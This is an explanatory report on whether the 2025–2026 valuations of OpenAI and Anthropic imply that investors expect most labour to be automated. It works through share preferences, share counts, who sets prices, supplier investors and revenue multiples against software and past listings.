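# Does a high valuation of an AI lab mean its investors expect most labour to be automated?

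## What the claim says and what is needed to test it

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. The two that matter most here are OpenAI, which released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models. Both sell access to their models by subscription, and businesses can instead pay by usage. Both have also raised money by selling shares, at prices that rose very fast. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and at about $1.5 trillion in November 2026, when it listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $852 billion in the year to March 2026, and the company was still private in early December 2026.

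One reading of these prices is that investors expect machines to do most human work. The strongest argument for this reading is based on revenue. OpenAI took in about $2 billion in March 2026, so its new shareholders paid about 35 times annual sales at that rate. On this argument, a company that sells ordinary software could grow for a decade and still not earn enough to repay such a price, and only the world's spending on wages is large enough to do so. The buyers also include experienced investors, such as Fidelity, T. Rowe Price, Blackstone and Singapore's state investors GIC and Temasek, all listed in Anthropic's May funding announcement (Anthropic, 2026). Such firms can work out what revenue these prices require, the reasoning goes, so they must be paying for machines that replace workers.

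Each step in that argument is open to doubt. Sales may grow faster than software sales usually do. Anthropic's revenue rose from $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the same period of 2026, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. Labs may also earn money in ways other than selling access. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, reviews the public evidence for several of these, including royalties on new drugs and ownership stakes in other businesses. A lab can also earn a great deal by helping people work, without replacing most of them.

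Inferring investors' beliefs from a price is a separate difficulty, because buyers who expect quite different futures can agree on the same price. Peterson calculates what revenue the labs would need under stated assumptions, but grants that such calculations cannot establish what investors actually expected.

### What counts as automation of most labour

Automation of most labour means AI and robots doing the work that now earns more than half of the world's labour income. Labour income is all pay for work, including the part of self-employed people's earnings that comes from their work. A farmer's labour income, for example, includes the return for hours in the field but not the return on the land. The threshold is a share of today's pay, not of jobs or tasks. The definition applies whether the workers then retire, lose their income or move to jobs that do not yet exist.

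AI can automate many tasks and still fall well short of automating most labour. Suppose an accountant's job consists of forty tasks, and software takes over twenty of them, mostly data entry and routine checks. If those twenty took up one day in five, the software has automated half the tasks but only a fifth of the paid time. Much of the world's pay also goes to people who build, drive, cook, clean and nurse, and software cannot do that work without capable robots.

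Selling a tool to most workers is also different from automating most labour. If a billion people each paid a lab $30 a month for an assistant, the lab would collect $360 billion a year, about seven times OpenAI's annualised revenue in November 2026. Those people might all still hold the same jobs. A lab can therefore grow very large by selling to nearly every worker while people still do most of the work.

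### Three versions of the claim

"Investors expect most labour to be automated" is ambiguous, and much of the disagreement about lab valuations comes from sliding between its meanings.

On the *likelihood* version, investors think most labour is more likely than not to be automated within the period over which they hope to earn their money back. The *pricing-in* version is much weaker. It holds that the price would be lower if buyers gave automation of most labour no chance, which can be true even if they put the chance at one in twenty. The *necessity* version is about the company rather than anyone's beliefs. It holds that, at today's price, a lab will earn enough to repay its shareholders only if most labour is automated.

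Any of these can be true without the others. An investor might be nearly certain of automation but pay nothing extra for a lab's shares because they expect competitors or governments to take the profits. The necessity version could be true even if no investor had ever thought about automation; they would then have overpaid, or be counting on selling at a higher price. Investors who know that their return depends on automation still don't have to think it likely, just as someone who buys a fairly priced lottery ticket doesn't have to expect to win.

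The versions also call for different evidence. We can learn what investors believe partly from what they say and what else they buy. Whether a high valuation requires automation depends on how much a lab could earn if people still did most of the work. To test the pricing-in version, we need to estimate what the lab would be worth without automation and compare that with the price.

### The finance terms, worked on a small company

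Larkfield, an invented company that sells invoice-checking software, has 10 million shares, and investors buy 2 million new ones at $10 each. Its *post-money valuation* is the price per share in the funding round multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones. That is 12 million times $10, or $120 million. The pre-money valuation excludes the $20 million raised, so it is $100 million. OpenAI's $852 billion figure is also a post-money valuation. *Scaling AI for everyone* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the round's first investments in February at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, and the round grew to $122 billion by March, for a total of $852 billion. Larkfield's investors paid only $20 million for a sixth of the company, and the valuation applies their price to every other share, whatever rights those shares carry.

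Larkfield's customers paid it $500,000 last month. *Run-rate revenue* is revenue from a recent short period, usually a month, scaled up to a year, so Larkfield's is $6 million. Its sales over the past twelve months were only $3.5 million, because it was smaller for most of that time. The *revenue multiple* is the valuation divided by annual or run-rate revenue. Larkfield's is 20 on run-rate revenue and 34 on the past year's sales, so a quoted multiple means little unless the reader knows which revenue figure was used.

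The *free cash flow margin* is the share of revenue left for investors after operating costs, taxes and investment. If Larkfield's revenue reaches $144 million in ten years, 24 times today's run rate, and its margin is then 25%, it will have $36 million a year for its owners. Fast-growing labs can be far from such a margin. OpenAI projects that it will burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to a report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Accounting losses are a poor substitute for this measure. Anthropic posted a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but Oreskovic attributes most of it to the way the company accounted for its convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

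Investors convert future cash into its value today using a *discount rate*, the yearly return they require. At 15%, a dollar ten years away is worth 1/1.15¹⁰ dollars today, or about 25 cents. If Larkfield pays out its $36 million every year from the eleventh year on, with no further growth, a buyer who requires 15% would pay $36 million / 0.15 = $240 million for those payments at the end of year ten. That is worth about $60 million today. Leaving aside any cash paid out earlier, a 24-fold rise in sales therefore justifies about half of what investors paid.

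What could account for the other half? Investors may see a second future, in which the program replaces invoice clerks everywhere and Larkfield is worth $660 million in today's money. The *expected value* of the company is the value in each future multiplied by the probability of that future, added up. With *p* as the probability that the program replaces the clerks, and amounts in millions of dollars:

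120 = *p* × 660 + (1 − *p*) × 60

The solution is *p* = 10%. These investors knowingly pay $120 million even though they think the clerks will very probably keep their jobs. The pricing-in version of the claim is therefore true of them, but the likelihood version is false.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If the discount rate is just under 11% instead of 15%, the ordinary future alone is worth $120 million, and the price implies nothing about clerks. If the ordinary future is worth zero, *p* rises to 18% and the necessity version holds, since shareholders recover their money only if the clerks are replaced. If the ordinary future stays at $60 million, *p* exceeds one half only if the second future is worth less than $180 million. For a given price, the more a company would gain from replacing workers, the lower the probability that its price implies. Arguing that automation would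 make a lab extremely valuable therefore weakens the case that its investors think automation is likely.

### Prices and revenues, March 2025 to December 2026

Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering, the first sale of its shares to the general public, at $83 a share on 18 November. That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that people have rights to but do not yet hold. The share price has swung widely since then. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports a first-day close of just over $97. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), the shares were at roughly $82 on 24 November and above $110 a week later, around the time that an index of very large companies added them. Forlini reports that they traded about 45% above the offer price on 4 December. That is roughly $120 a share,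 or about $2.2 trillion on the same count of shares.

Expectations about the future of human labour probably did not shift by nearly half in ten days. Index funds buy whatever is in the index, regardless of what their managers believe, and a newly listed share can swing for many other reasons. Any probability of automation derived from Anthropic's price should therefore include the date of that price.

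OpenAI's latest funding round had not closed by 4 December. In September the company hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. Too few investors came forward, and it now seeks up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion and had given investors more time to commit. *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) repeats an earlier CNBC figure of $15 billion, but the *Financial Times* report is later and more detailed, so it deserves more weight. Some investors have therefore accepted the $1.25 trillion valuation, for a combined stake of less than 1%, while others have declined it. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, cites the same newspaper on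 investors' doubts about OpenAI's opaque accounts and how fast it spends its cash. These are ordinary reasons to refuse a share, and neither depends on a view about automation.

The table sets each price beside the revenue known at about the same time.

| Date | Company and event | Valuation | Reported revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI, funding round | $300bn | None in the announcement | Peterson |
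| September 2025 | Anthropic, funding round | $183bn | Run rate above $5bn | Peterson |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, funding round | $380bn | Run rate of $14bn | Peterson |
| March 2026 | OpenAI, funding round | $852bn | About $2bn a month | Peterson |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, funding round | $965bn | Run rate above $47bn | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, stock-market listing | About $1.5tn | $33.2bn in the nine months to 30 September | Oreskovic |
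| Early December 2026 | OpenAI, round still open | $1.25tn sought | Run rate of about $50bn | Faisal; Forlini |
| 4 December 2026 | Anthropic, trading at about $120 a share | About $2.2tn | No newer figure | Forlini |

The figures in the revenue column are only roughly comparable. Run-rate revenue has no official definition, and Forlini notes that companies may annualise revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day. OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of customers' usage, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. EconoTimes puts OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $10 billion, or $40 billion annualised, compared with a run rate of $50 billion at the quarter's end. Growth within the quarter accounts for some of that gap. Anthropic's $17 billion for the same quarter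 is $68 billion annualised. Peterson adds that labs seem to count sales through cloud companies differently, with some recording the full amount the customer pays and others only their own share.

Even so, the column weakens the simplest form of the argument. Anthropic's valuation rose about fivefold between September 2025 and May 2026, while its run-rate revenue rose about ninefold. Investors therefore paid less for each dollar of current sales, so a record valuation does not by itself show that they had become more confident of automation.

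The first step in testing the claim is to establish what an announced price measures and how the labs' revenue multiples compare with those of software companies. The next is to estimate the future revenue the price requires, the amount of automated work that revenue would represent, and what a lab would be worth if AI automated most labour. Together, these give the probability of most labour being automated that the price implies. This result can be checked against interest rates, other companies' shares and investors' own statements.

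## Establish what the announced price measures

In May 2026 investors paid $65 billion for new Anthropic shares, about 7% of the company. The $965 billion valuation applies the price they paid to every other share, which can overstate what the company is worth. It also leaves out the views of everyone who declined to buy.

### Shares with protection

Investors in a private company usually buy *preferred shares*, which carry rights that the *common shares* of founders and employees lack. The most common of these rights is a liquidation preference. If someone buys the company or it closes down, preferred shareholders can take back what they paid before common shareholders receive anything. In the standard "non-participating" form, they must choose between that repayment and a share of the proceeds in proportion to their stake.

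Take Larkfield again, the invented invoice-software company whose investors paid $20 million for 2 million of its 12 million shares. Suppose they hold this right, and a larger firm will soon buy the company. There is an even chance that the buyer pays $168 million. Otherwise, the product fails and the buyer pays only $12 million.

| Sale price of Larkfield | Each preferred share receives | Each common share receives |
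|---|---|---|
| $168 million | $14 | $14 |
| $12 million | $6 | $0 |
| Average | $10 | $7 |

In the bad case the new investors take the entire $12 million. Their shares are worth $10 each on average, which is what they paid. But a common share is worth $7 and the whole company $90 million, so the post-money valuation of $120 million is a third too high.

An error of that size greatly changes the estimated chance of automation. The earlier equation for Larkfield started from $120 million and gave a 10% chance that its program replaces invoice clerks everywhere. Starting from $90 million, with the other inputs unchanged, it gives 5%. The ordinary business accounts for $60 million either way, so the entire $30 million error falls in the part of the price that seems to be a bet on replacing clerks.

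*Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) estimated the size of this error for 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. It used the share terms in each company's legal filings to value every class of share separately, then added up the results. The reported valuations were on average 48% above this fair value, and 14 were more than twice the fair value. Common shares, which had none of the protections, were overvalued by 56%. After the correction, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

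Many of these companies had given their latest investors more than a plain preference. Gornall and Strebulaev found that 30% promised them repayment ahead of all other investors, 24% let them veto a stock-market listing at too low a price, and 15% guaranteed them a minimum return in a listing. The method assumes that the latest investors paid a fair price for their own shares, so it corrects for the terms of the shares but not for any excess optimism.

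American companies set one price for preferred shares in a funding round and another for common shares in their tax filings. Kurz, Stricker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* that one firm can therefore have two quite different valuations on the same date.

Dividing the labs' headline valuations by 1.48 would give about $576 billion for OpenAI in March 2026 and $652 billion for Anthropic in May. Neither figure is very reliable, because the correction depends on the terms of each company's shares. Forge Global, a marketplace for private shares, lists Anthropic's May shares as having a plain non-participating liquidation preference equal to the purchase price. This right is worth most when a company may have to sell itself for a low price, and it normally lapses in a stock-market listing, when preferred shares turn into common shares. Anthropic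 announced on 1 June, days after the round, that it had filed confidentially for a listing, so the May buyers could expect to lose the preference within months. Unless they also had a guarantee tied to the listing price, Anthropic's May valuation was probably overstated by well under 48%.

OpenAI is harder to judge. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, disclosed that it was buying $30 billion of preferred shares, but Peterson notes that the announcement does not describe OpenAI's full capital structure. OpenAI also does not plan to list until 2027, which leaves more time for the preferred shares' protection to matter.

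Special terms cannot account for Anthropic's present price. Since 19 November, investors have been able to buy its common shares, which carry no preference, on the stock exchange, and they have valued the company well above the $965 billion of the May round.

### One price range, three valuations

A different difficulty with a listing is deciding how many shares to count. On 10 November Anthropic proposed to sell its shares at $70 to $78 each. Reuters used the outstanding shares listed in the filing to put the valuation at up to $1.02 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026). Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*, gave $1.4 trillion for the same price range. A figure of $1.33 trillion also circulated.

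*Outstanding shares* are those that people already hold. The *fully diluted* count adds shares that people, mostly employees, have a right to receive later through stock options or restricted shares that they earn by staying at the company. Dina's $1.4 trillion valuation is explicitly fully diluted, at $78 a share, and leaving out options and restricted shares lowers it to about $1 trillion. The two valuations imply roughly 13.1 billion outstanding shares and 17.9 billion fully diluted. The $1.33 trillion figure fits the same fully diluted count at $74 a share, the midpoint of the range.

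The table applies both counts to Anthropic's main prices in November. The counts are approximate and leave out the shares Anthropic added when it enlarged the offering.

| Price per share | On outstanding shares | Fully diluted |
|---|---|---|
| $70, bottom of the range | $0.92tn | $1.26tn |
| $74, midpoint | $0.97tn | $1.33tn |
| $78, top of the range | $1.02tn | $1.40tn |
| $83, final offer price | $1.09tn | $1.49tn |
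| $97, first-day close | $1.27tn | $1.74tn |
| $111.50, first trade | $1.46tn | $2.00tn |

Mixing share counts can make a fall in value look larger than it was. *Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation* (Sorace, 2026) compared the $1.02 trillion valuation with the $1.5 trillion that bankers and investors had discussed earlier, a fall of about a third. If the earlier figure was fully diluted, as seems likely, the fall on a fully diluted basis was 7%. On the first day of trading, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) valued the company at more than $2 trillion at the open, and *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gave $1.3 trillion at the close. Together, these figures imply that Anthropic lost 35% of its value during the day, but its share price fell only 13%.

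The diluted share count is better for testing what profits would justify a price. Employees with options and restricted shares will share in any future profits, so someone who buys a share gets about one 18-billionth of those profits rather than one 13-billionth. The diluted count is slightly too high, since employees must pay to exercise their options and some will leave before they earn their shares. Valuations in funding rounds usually include options too, so the right comparison for May's $965 billion is the $1.5 trillion at which Anthropic priced its offering, rather than the $1.09 trillion that its outstanding shares alone would give.

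### Who sets the price

The price in a share sale reflects the opinions of the investors who buy, and the others affect it only by not buying. It therefore doesn't weight every investor's opinion equally, as a poll would.

The economist Edward Miller argued in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977) that when investors disagree, the most optimistic ones can set the price. Suppose 100 funds have the same amount to invest, and their estimates of a lab's value are spread evenly from $200 billion to $1.8 trillion, with an average of $1 trillion. If the lab needs money from only ten of them, it can charge about $1.64 trillion, which the ten most optimistic funds will accept and the other ninety think is too high. More disagreement raises the price even if the average estimate stays the same, because the top ten estimates move up.

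Pessimists can lower the price if they can sell short, which means borrowing a share, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. If pessimists in the example sell short twice as many shares as the lab is selling, thirty funds must buy instead of ten, and the price falls to about $1.32 trillion. Michael Harrison and David Kreps added in 1978 that, where short selling is impossible, a price can exceed even the most optimistic buyer's estimate of what the share will earn, because each buyer may hope to resell to someone who will pay more.

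There is almost no way to short a private company's shares. Few holders could lend them, and the company can often decide who trades them. Anthropic published a list of platforms not authorised to deal in its shares, then removed half of the names after complaints, according to The Next Web. Before the listing, traders could bet on a fall in a small cryptocurrency market, but it delivered no real Anthropic shares, so its prices had little effect on what investors paid for them. Optimists dominated even there. Protos' *Crypto traders paid 8,700% annualized fees to bet on Anthropic* reports that over one weekend betting on a rise cost more than betting on a fall, the reverse of the usual arrangement.

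If the 100 funds disagree mainly about automation, a probability of automation worked out from the $1.64 trillion price is the tenth most enthusiastic fund's estimate, and the ninety less enthusiastic funds think automation is less likely. But the funds might equally disagree about competition, profit margins or the cost of computing, in which case the spread of their valuations has nothing to do with automation.

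However, Miller's effect shrinks as the stake for sale grows, and the labs have been selling very large stakes. A company cannot raise $65 billion from a few enthusiasts. Forge Global names 19 key investors in the main part of Anthropic's May round, among them Fidelity, Capital Group, Baillie Gifford and D. E. Shaw. Large institutions like these can refuse a price without losing much.

Some investors evidently pushed back on the price. Dina reports that Anthropic's guidance to investors fell from close to $2 trillion to $1.4 trillion in the six weeks before it set its price range, and The Straits Times reports that potential buyers were pressing for a lower valuation. OpenAI also had to lower its price. According to Stan, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, but this was evidently not true at every price.

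If the absence of pessimists had greatly inflated Anthropic's private valuation, the price should have dropped once the company listed on the Nasdaq and they could sell short. The shares did fall at first, by more than 10% on their second day (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, 2026). They then slipped below the offer price, even though three brokers had just published favourable forecasts (Moadel, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*, 2026). But the fall did not last, and the shares soon rose 34% in a week (Moadel, *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, 2026).

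The market price stayed well above the May valuation. Even at $80 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion on the diluted count, about 50% more than in May. This counts against the idea that private investors had paid far more than a public market would support. It does not prove that the May price was right, because the company had grown in the meantime. Its run-rate revenue rose from above $47 billion in May to roughly $81 billion at the end of October, a larger percentage increase than the valuation's.

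The test also depends on whether pessimists could sell short in practice, because newly listed shares can be very expensive to borrow. IHS Markit, a financial data firm, recorded a fee of 100% a year for shares of Lyft, the ride-hailing company, on the first day that buyers took delivery of them, and nearly 40% for Facebook's. But Uber's shares never cost much to borrow because so many were available to trade.

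The nearest precedent for Anthropic's listing is SpaceX's, which raised $75 billion in June 2026. EquiLend's *SpaceX Bears Breach Orbit* (2026) reports that the number of SpaceX shares on loan rose from 18.6 million to 211.6 million in under four weeks, while borrowing them cost about 1.5% a year. By late July, short sellers had sold nearly a third of the company's shares, presumably meaning a third of those free to trade, according to Semafor's *Bets against AI companies spike* (2026). Betting against a giant listing is therefore practical. Pessimists were betting against Anthropic by late November, as *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears* reports, but the price still rose.

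Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold $119.5 billion of shares, about 8% of the company at the offer price, so buyers had to be found for only a small part of it. Most of the rest belongs to employees and earlier investors, many of whom have agreed not to sell for a set period, known as a lock-up. When the lock-ups expire, holders who think the price is too high will be able to sell, and the price will reflect a wider range of views than it did in early December.

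Not all the buyers were professionals. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in the offering for individual investors, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. The argument that experienced firms must have worked out what revenue would justify the price does not apply to these individuals.

### Investors who also sell to the lab

Peterson points out that investors who supply computing to an AI lab may gain from those sales as well as from their shares. Alongside its public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately to a group that included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. These companies design or make the chips and memory that AI systems run on, or rent out computing. Anthropic has promised to spend nearly $900 billion on computing, with partners that include Google and Amazon.

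An investor that also sells to the lab can rationally pay more for shares than it thinks they are worth. Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for shares that it values at $8 billion, and the lab spends all of that money on the chipmaker's chips, which it could not otherwise have afforded. If half of the sale is profit, the chipmaker earns $5 billion, which more than covers the $2 billion it overpaid for the shares.

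More generally, let *m* be the supplier's profit margin and *s* the share of its investment that comes back as orders it would not otherwise have received. The supplier breaks even if it pays

1 / (1 − *m* × *s*)

times what it believes the shares are worth. With a margin of one half and all of the money coming back, it can pay double. If only a fifth of the money comes back as extra orders, it can pay just 11% more.

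Whether a supplier gains by overpaying therefore depends on how many of the orders are extra. If a lab could have raised the same money elsewhere, it would have bought the chips anyway, and the supplier gains nothing by overpaying. Anthropic was probably close to that position by 18 November. The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026) reports that the company priced its shares above the proposed range and sold about 19% more of them than planned. But the suppliers had agreed to invest by 10 November, when other investors were still pressing for a lower price and AI shares had just fallen sharply. A promise of $26 billion may have been worth more to Anthropic then, and therefore more to its suppliers too.

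Suppliers also have less need than other shareholders to predict which lab will succeed. TSMC, which makes chips for much of the industry, planned to invest up to $1 billion in total in Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Dina. Such a supplier can profit from both labs' spending even if one of them never repays its shareholders. TSMC's planned investment is good evidence that it expects AI companies to keep buying chips, but much weaker evidence of what it expects to happen to human labour.

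The suppliers' $26 billion was a little over a fifth of what Anthropic's listing raised. The proportion was similar in the May round, where large cloud companies provided $15 billion of the $65 billion. Those companies had committed their money before the round, so their investment is weak evidence of what they thought of a $965 billion valuation. Most of the money in the public offering came from other investors, who had no chip sales to make up for overpaying. The suppliers still affected the price those investors paid, because without them Anthropic would have had to sell the last $26 billion of shares to ordinary buyers, including some less enthusiastic ones, probably by lowering the price.

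## Compare the revenue multiple with those of software companies

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the company under industry code 7372, which American regulators use for prepackaged software. Investors pay several times more per dollar of sales for Anthropic than they usually pay for software companies. People who think the price reflects a forecast of automation often start from that gap, so it matters how wide it is and how much of it fast growth can explain.

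### The labs' multiples

| Date | Company | Valuation | Annual revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $183bn | Run rate above $5bn | 37 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $380bn | Run rate of $14bn | 27 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $852bn | $24bn, from $2bn a month | 35.5 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $965bn | Run rate above $47bn | 20.5 |
| 18 November 2026 | Anthropic, offer price | $1.5tn | $68bn, third quarter times four | 22 |
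| Early December 2026 | OpenAI, price sought | $1.25tn | Run rate of $50bn | 25 |
| 4 December 2026 | Anthropic, market price | $2.2tn | $68bn, third quarter times four | 32 |

Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold between September 2025 and its listing, while its revenue multiple fell from 37 to 22. Annual revenue grew nearly 14-fold over the same period, which more than accounts for the rise in valuation.

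The multiple could have fallen even if investors stayed just as confident of automation. A company with $68 billion of sales usually has less growth ahead of it than one with $5 billion, and that alone leads buyers to pay less per dollar of sales.

OpenAI's multiple in March was well above Anthropic's in May, although Anthropic was growing faster. In *OpenAI*, an analyst's note for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) relates OpenAI's price to its having roughly 900 million weekly users but revenue of only about $25 billion a year. Most of those users pay nothing, but OpenAI could show them advertisements, and an investor might pay a high multiple for that reason. According to Rolfes (2026), in *An Eye on OpenAI*, the company projects $2.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. Rolfes doubts that it can grow so fast, since Google took about 17 years to reach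 $100 billion. But an investor who believed the projection would have a reason, largely unrelated to replacing workers, to pay 35 times revenue.

### What investors have paid for other companies

In about 2024, listed software companies traded at an average of seven times their expected revenue for the coming year, according to figures from the investment firm Meritech Capital quoted by the technology news site The Information. The multiple of their current revenue would be somewhat higher. At the peak of the software boom in 2021, the median listed subscription-software company traded at roughly 17 times annualised revenue, according to the SaaS Capital Index.

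Anthropic's multiple at listing was therefore about three times an ordinary software multiple, but only about 30% above the median at the 2021 peak. Few people took that peak as a forecast about human labour. Software share prices have changed since 2024, but the average multiple would have had to triple to reach Anthropic's 22.

Investors often value young companies at much higher multiples of revenue than listed ones. The Information calculated that investors had valued eight startups selling services tied to language models at an average of 83 times projected sales. Three of the next four to raise money did so at about half that multiple. Among larger private companies, Rolfes puts Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing business data, at 24.8 times run-rate revenue in July 2026. That was higher than Anthropic's multiple in May, although Databricks also benefits from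 enthusiasm about AI.

Stock-market listings give a longer record. In *Anthropic backers eye $2 trillion valuation. Its projected Q2 revenue was $10.9B*, Buntz (2026) compares the offering valuations of several well-known companies with their revenue in the last full year before listing. The table adds Google, Anthropic and the data-software company Snowflake on the same basis.

| Listing | Valuation at offer price | Revenue in last full year | Multiple |
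|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 1997 | $438m | $15.7m | 28 |
| Google, 2004 | About $23bn | $1.5bn | 16 |
| Facebook, 2012 | $104bn | $3.7bn | 28 |
| Alibaba, 2014 | $168bn | $8.5bn | 20 |
| Uber, 2019 | $82bn | $11.3bn | 7 |
| Snowflake, 2020 | About $33bn | $265m | 125 |
| SpaceX, 2026 | $1.77tn | $18.7bn | 95 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | $1.5tn | $4.6bn | 327 |

Anthropic's multiple stands out mostly because it is based on 2025 revenue. By the time the company listed, it was taking in nearly four times as much in a quarter as in the whole of 2025. If we use the latest quarter's revenue times four for both companies, Anthropic's multiple drops to 22, slightly below Facebook's, which drops only to about 25.

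Snowflake is a useful case because it sells an ordinary product, a service businesses use to store and query their data. Investors valued the company at about 125 times its last full year's revenue because its sales were more than doubling each year.

The closest match to Anthropic's multiple comes from the 1999 internet boom. Mary Meeker, an analyst at the bank Morgan Stanley, followed 199 internet companies that in October 1999 were together worth about $450 billion, or 21 times their annual sales of about $21 billion. The Nasdaq Composite index lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Investors have thus paid 20 to 30 times revenue both for Facebook, which repaid them many times over, and for a group of companies that mostly did not. Neither price depended on machines doing most human work, though hopes of a quick resale may also have played a part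 in 1999.

These comparisons show that a multiple of 22 is unremarkable for a company with a few billion dollars of sales, so the multiple alone does not prove that investors expect most labour to be automated. But Anthropic is much larger than those companies were, and the growth that would justify its multiple may be much harder to find. Facebook's revenue grew about 32-fold in the ten years after 2011, from $3.7 billion to $118 billion. The same growth from $68 billion would take Anthropic to about $2.2 trillion a year, roughly three times Walmart's sales.

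### What moves a multiple

Take a company whose sales and cash flow grow at the same steady rate for ever. With *m* as its free cash flow margin, *r* as the discount rate and *g* as the growth rate, a fair price is the following multiple of next year's revenue:

*m* / (*r* − *g*)

With a margin of 25%, a discount rate of 10% and growth of 3%, the multiple is 0.25 / 0.07, or about 3.6. It rises to 5 if growth is 5%, if the discount rate is 8%, or if the margin is 35%. A 2% chance each year that a rival takes all the company's customers has nearly the same effect as adding two points to the discount rate, and lowers the multiple to about 2.8.

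Interest rates affect every company's multiple, because investors who can earn more on safe bonds also require higher returns from shares. Software companies' multiples peaked in 2021, while the US Federal Reserve was holding its interest rate near zero. They fell by more than half after it began raising rates in 2022, although people were using as much software as before.

The formula doesn't work when growth exceeds the discount rate, which can happen for years at a young company, though not forever. For such a company, it is easier to calculate how long revenue growth will take to bring the multiple down to a lower level. Suppose investors pay $20 billion for a company with $1 billion of revenue. If revenue quadruples and the price stays the same, the multiple falls from 20 to 5. At yearly growth *g*, this takes ln 4 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

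| Yearly growth | Years until revenue quadruples | Multiple if the price has not moved | Multiple at which the buyer has earned 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.3 | 5 | 10.5 |
| 100% | 2 | 5 | 6.6 |
| 300% | 1 | 5 | 5.8 |

The last column is included because a buyer earns nothing if the shares never rise. At 30% growth, the buyer needs the company to be valued at more than ten times revenue five years later, when growth may well have slowed. At 100% growth or more, an ordinary software multiple of seven is enough. Two companies valued at 20 times revenue can therefore be very different bets if their growth rates differ.

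Anthropic has so far been in the bottom row or beyond it. Its quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The September 2025 valuation of $183 billion was 37 times revenue at the time but only 2.7 times annualised revenue a year later. By the same measure, the February 2026 valuation was 5.6 times revenue by the third quarter. Prices that had seemed to depend on an extraordinary future looked like ordinary software prices after about a year of growth. Investors could not have been sure of that growth when they bought, and some may have expected it because they expected automation.

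Investors who buy at the listing need Anthropic to keep growing from a much larger base. Its sales must roughly triple, to about $214 billion a year, for $1.5 trillion to be seven times revenue. Nolan reports growth of 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. At 47% a quarter, sales would triple in about nine months. But Cape Fear Advisors (2026) point out in *Anthropic, First Read* that the third quarter was the first in which Anthropic added less revenue than in the quarter before, about $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion. If quarterly revenue keeps rising by $5.4 billion each quarter, tripling will take about 20 months. If growth drops to 30% a year, it will take more than four years.

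Some investors expect the faster paths. Buntz reports that Gavin Baker, chief investment officer of Atreides Management, predicted in June that Anthropic's annualised revenue could reach $200 billion to $300 billion by 2028. The listing price of $1.5 trillion would then be 5 to 7.5 times revenue. An investor who shares this forecast can buy at that price and expect an ordinary software multiple within about two years. The forecast does not settle how much work AI would have to take over for customers to spend $300 billion.

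Analysts sometimes adjust for growth by dividing the multiple by the percentage growth rate. A software company at seven times revenue with 20% growth scores 0.35. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 1,127% in a year, which gives it a score of about 0.02. This makes Anthropic look misleadingly cheap, because dividing by last year's growth only makes sense if that growth can be repeated. Another year at that rate would take annualised revenue above $800 billion. The adjustment works reasonably well for comparing companies growing at 20% and 30%, but very badly for an AI lab.

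### Run rate and reported revenue

The choice of revenue figure can change Anthropic's multiple at listing by a factor of more than 20.

| Revenue figure | Amount | Multiple at $1.5tn |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar year 2025 | $4.6bn | 327 |
| Twelve months to September 2026 | $35.3bn | 43 |
| Third quarter times four | $67.8bn | 22 |
| Estimated run rate at the end of October | $80bn | 19 |
| Run rate investors expected by the end of December | $100bn–$120bn | 12.5–15 |

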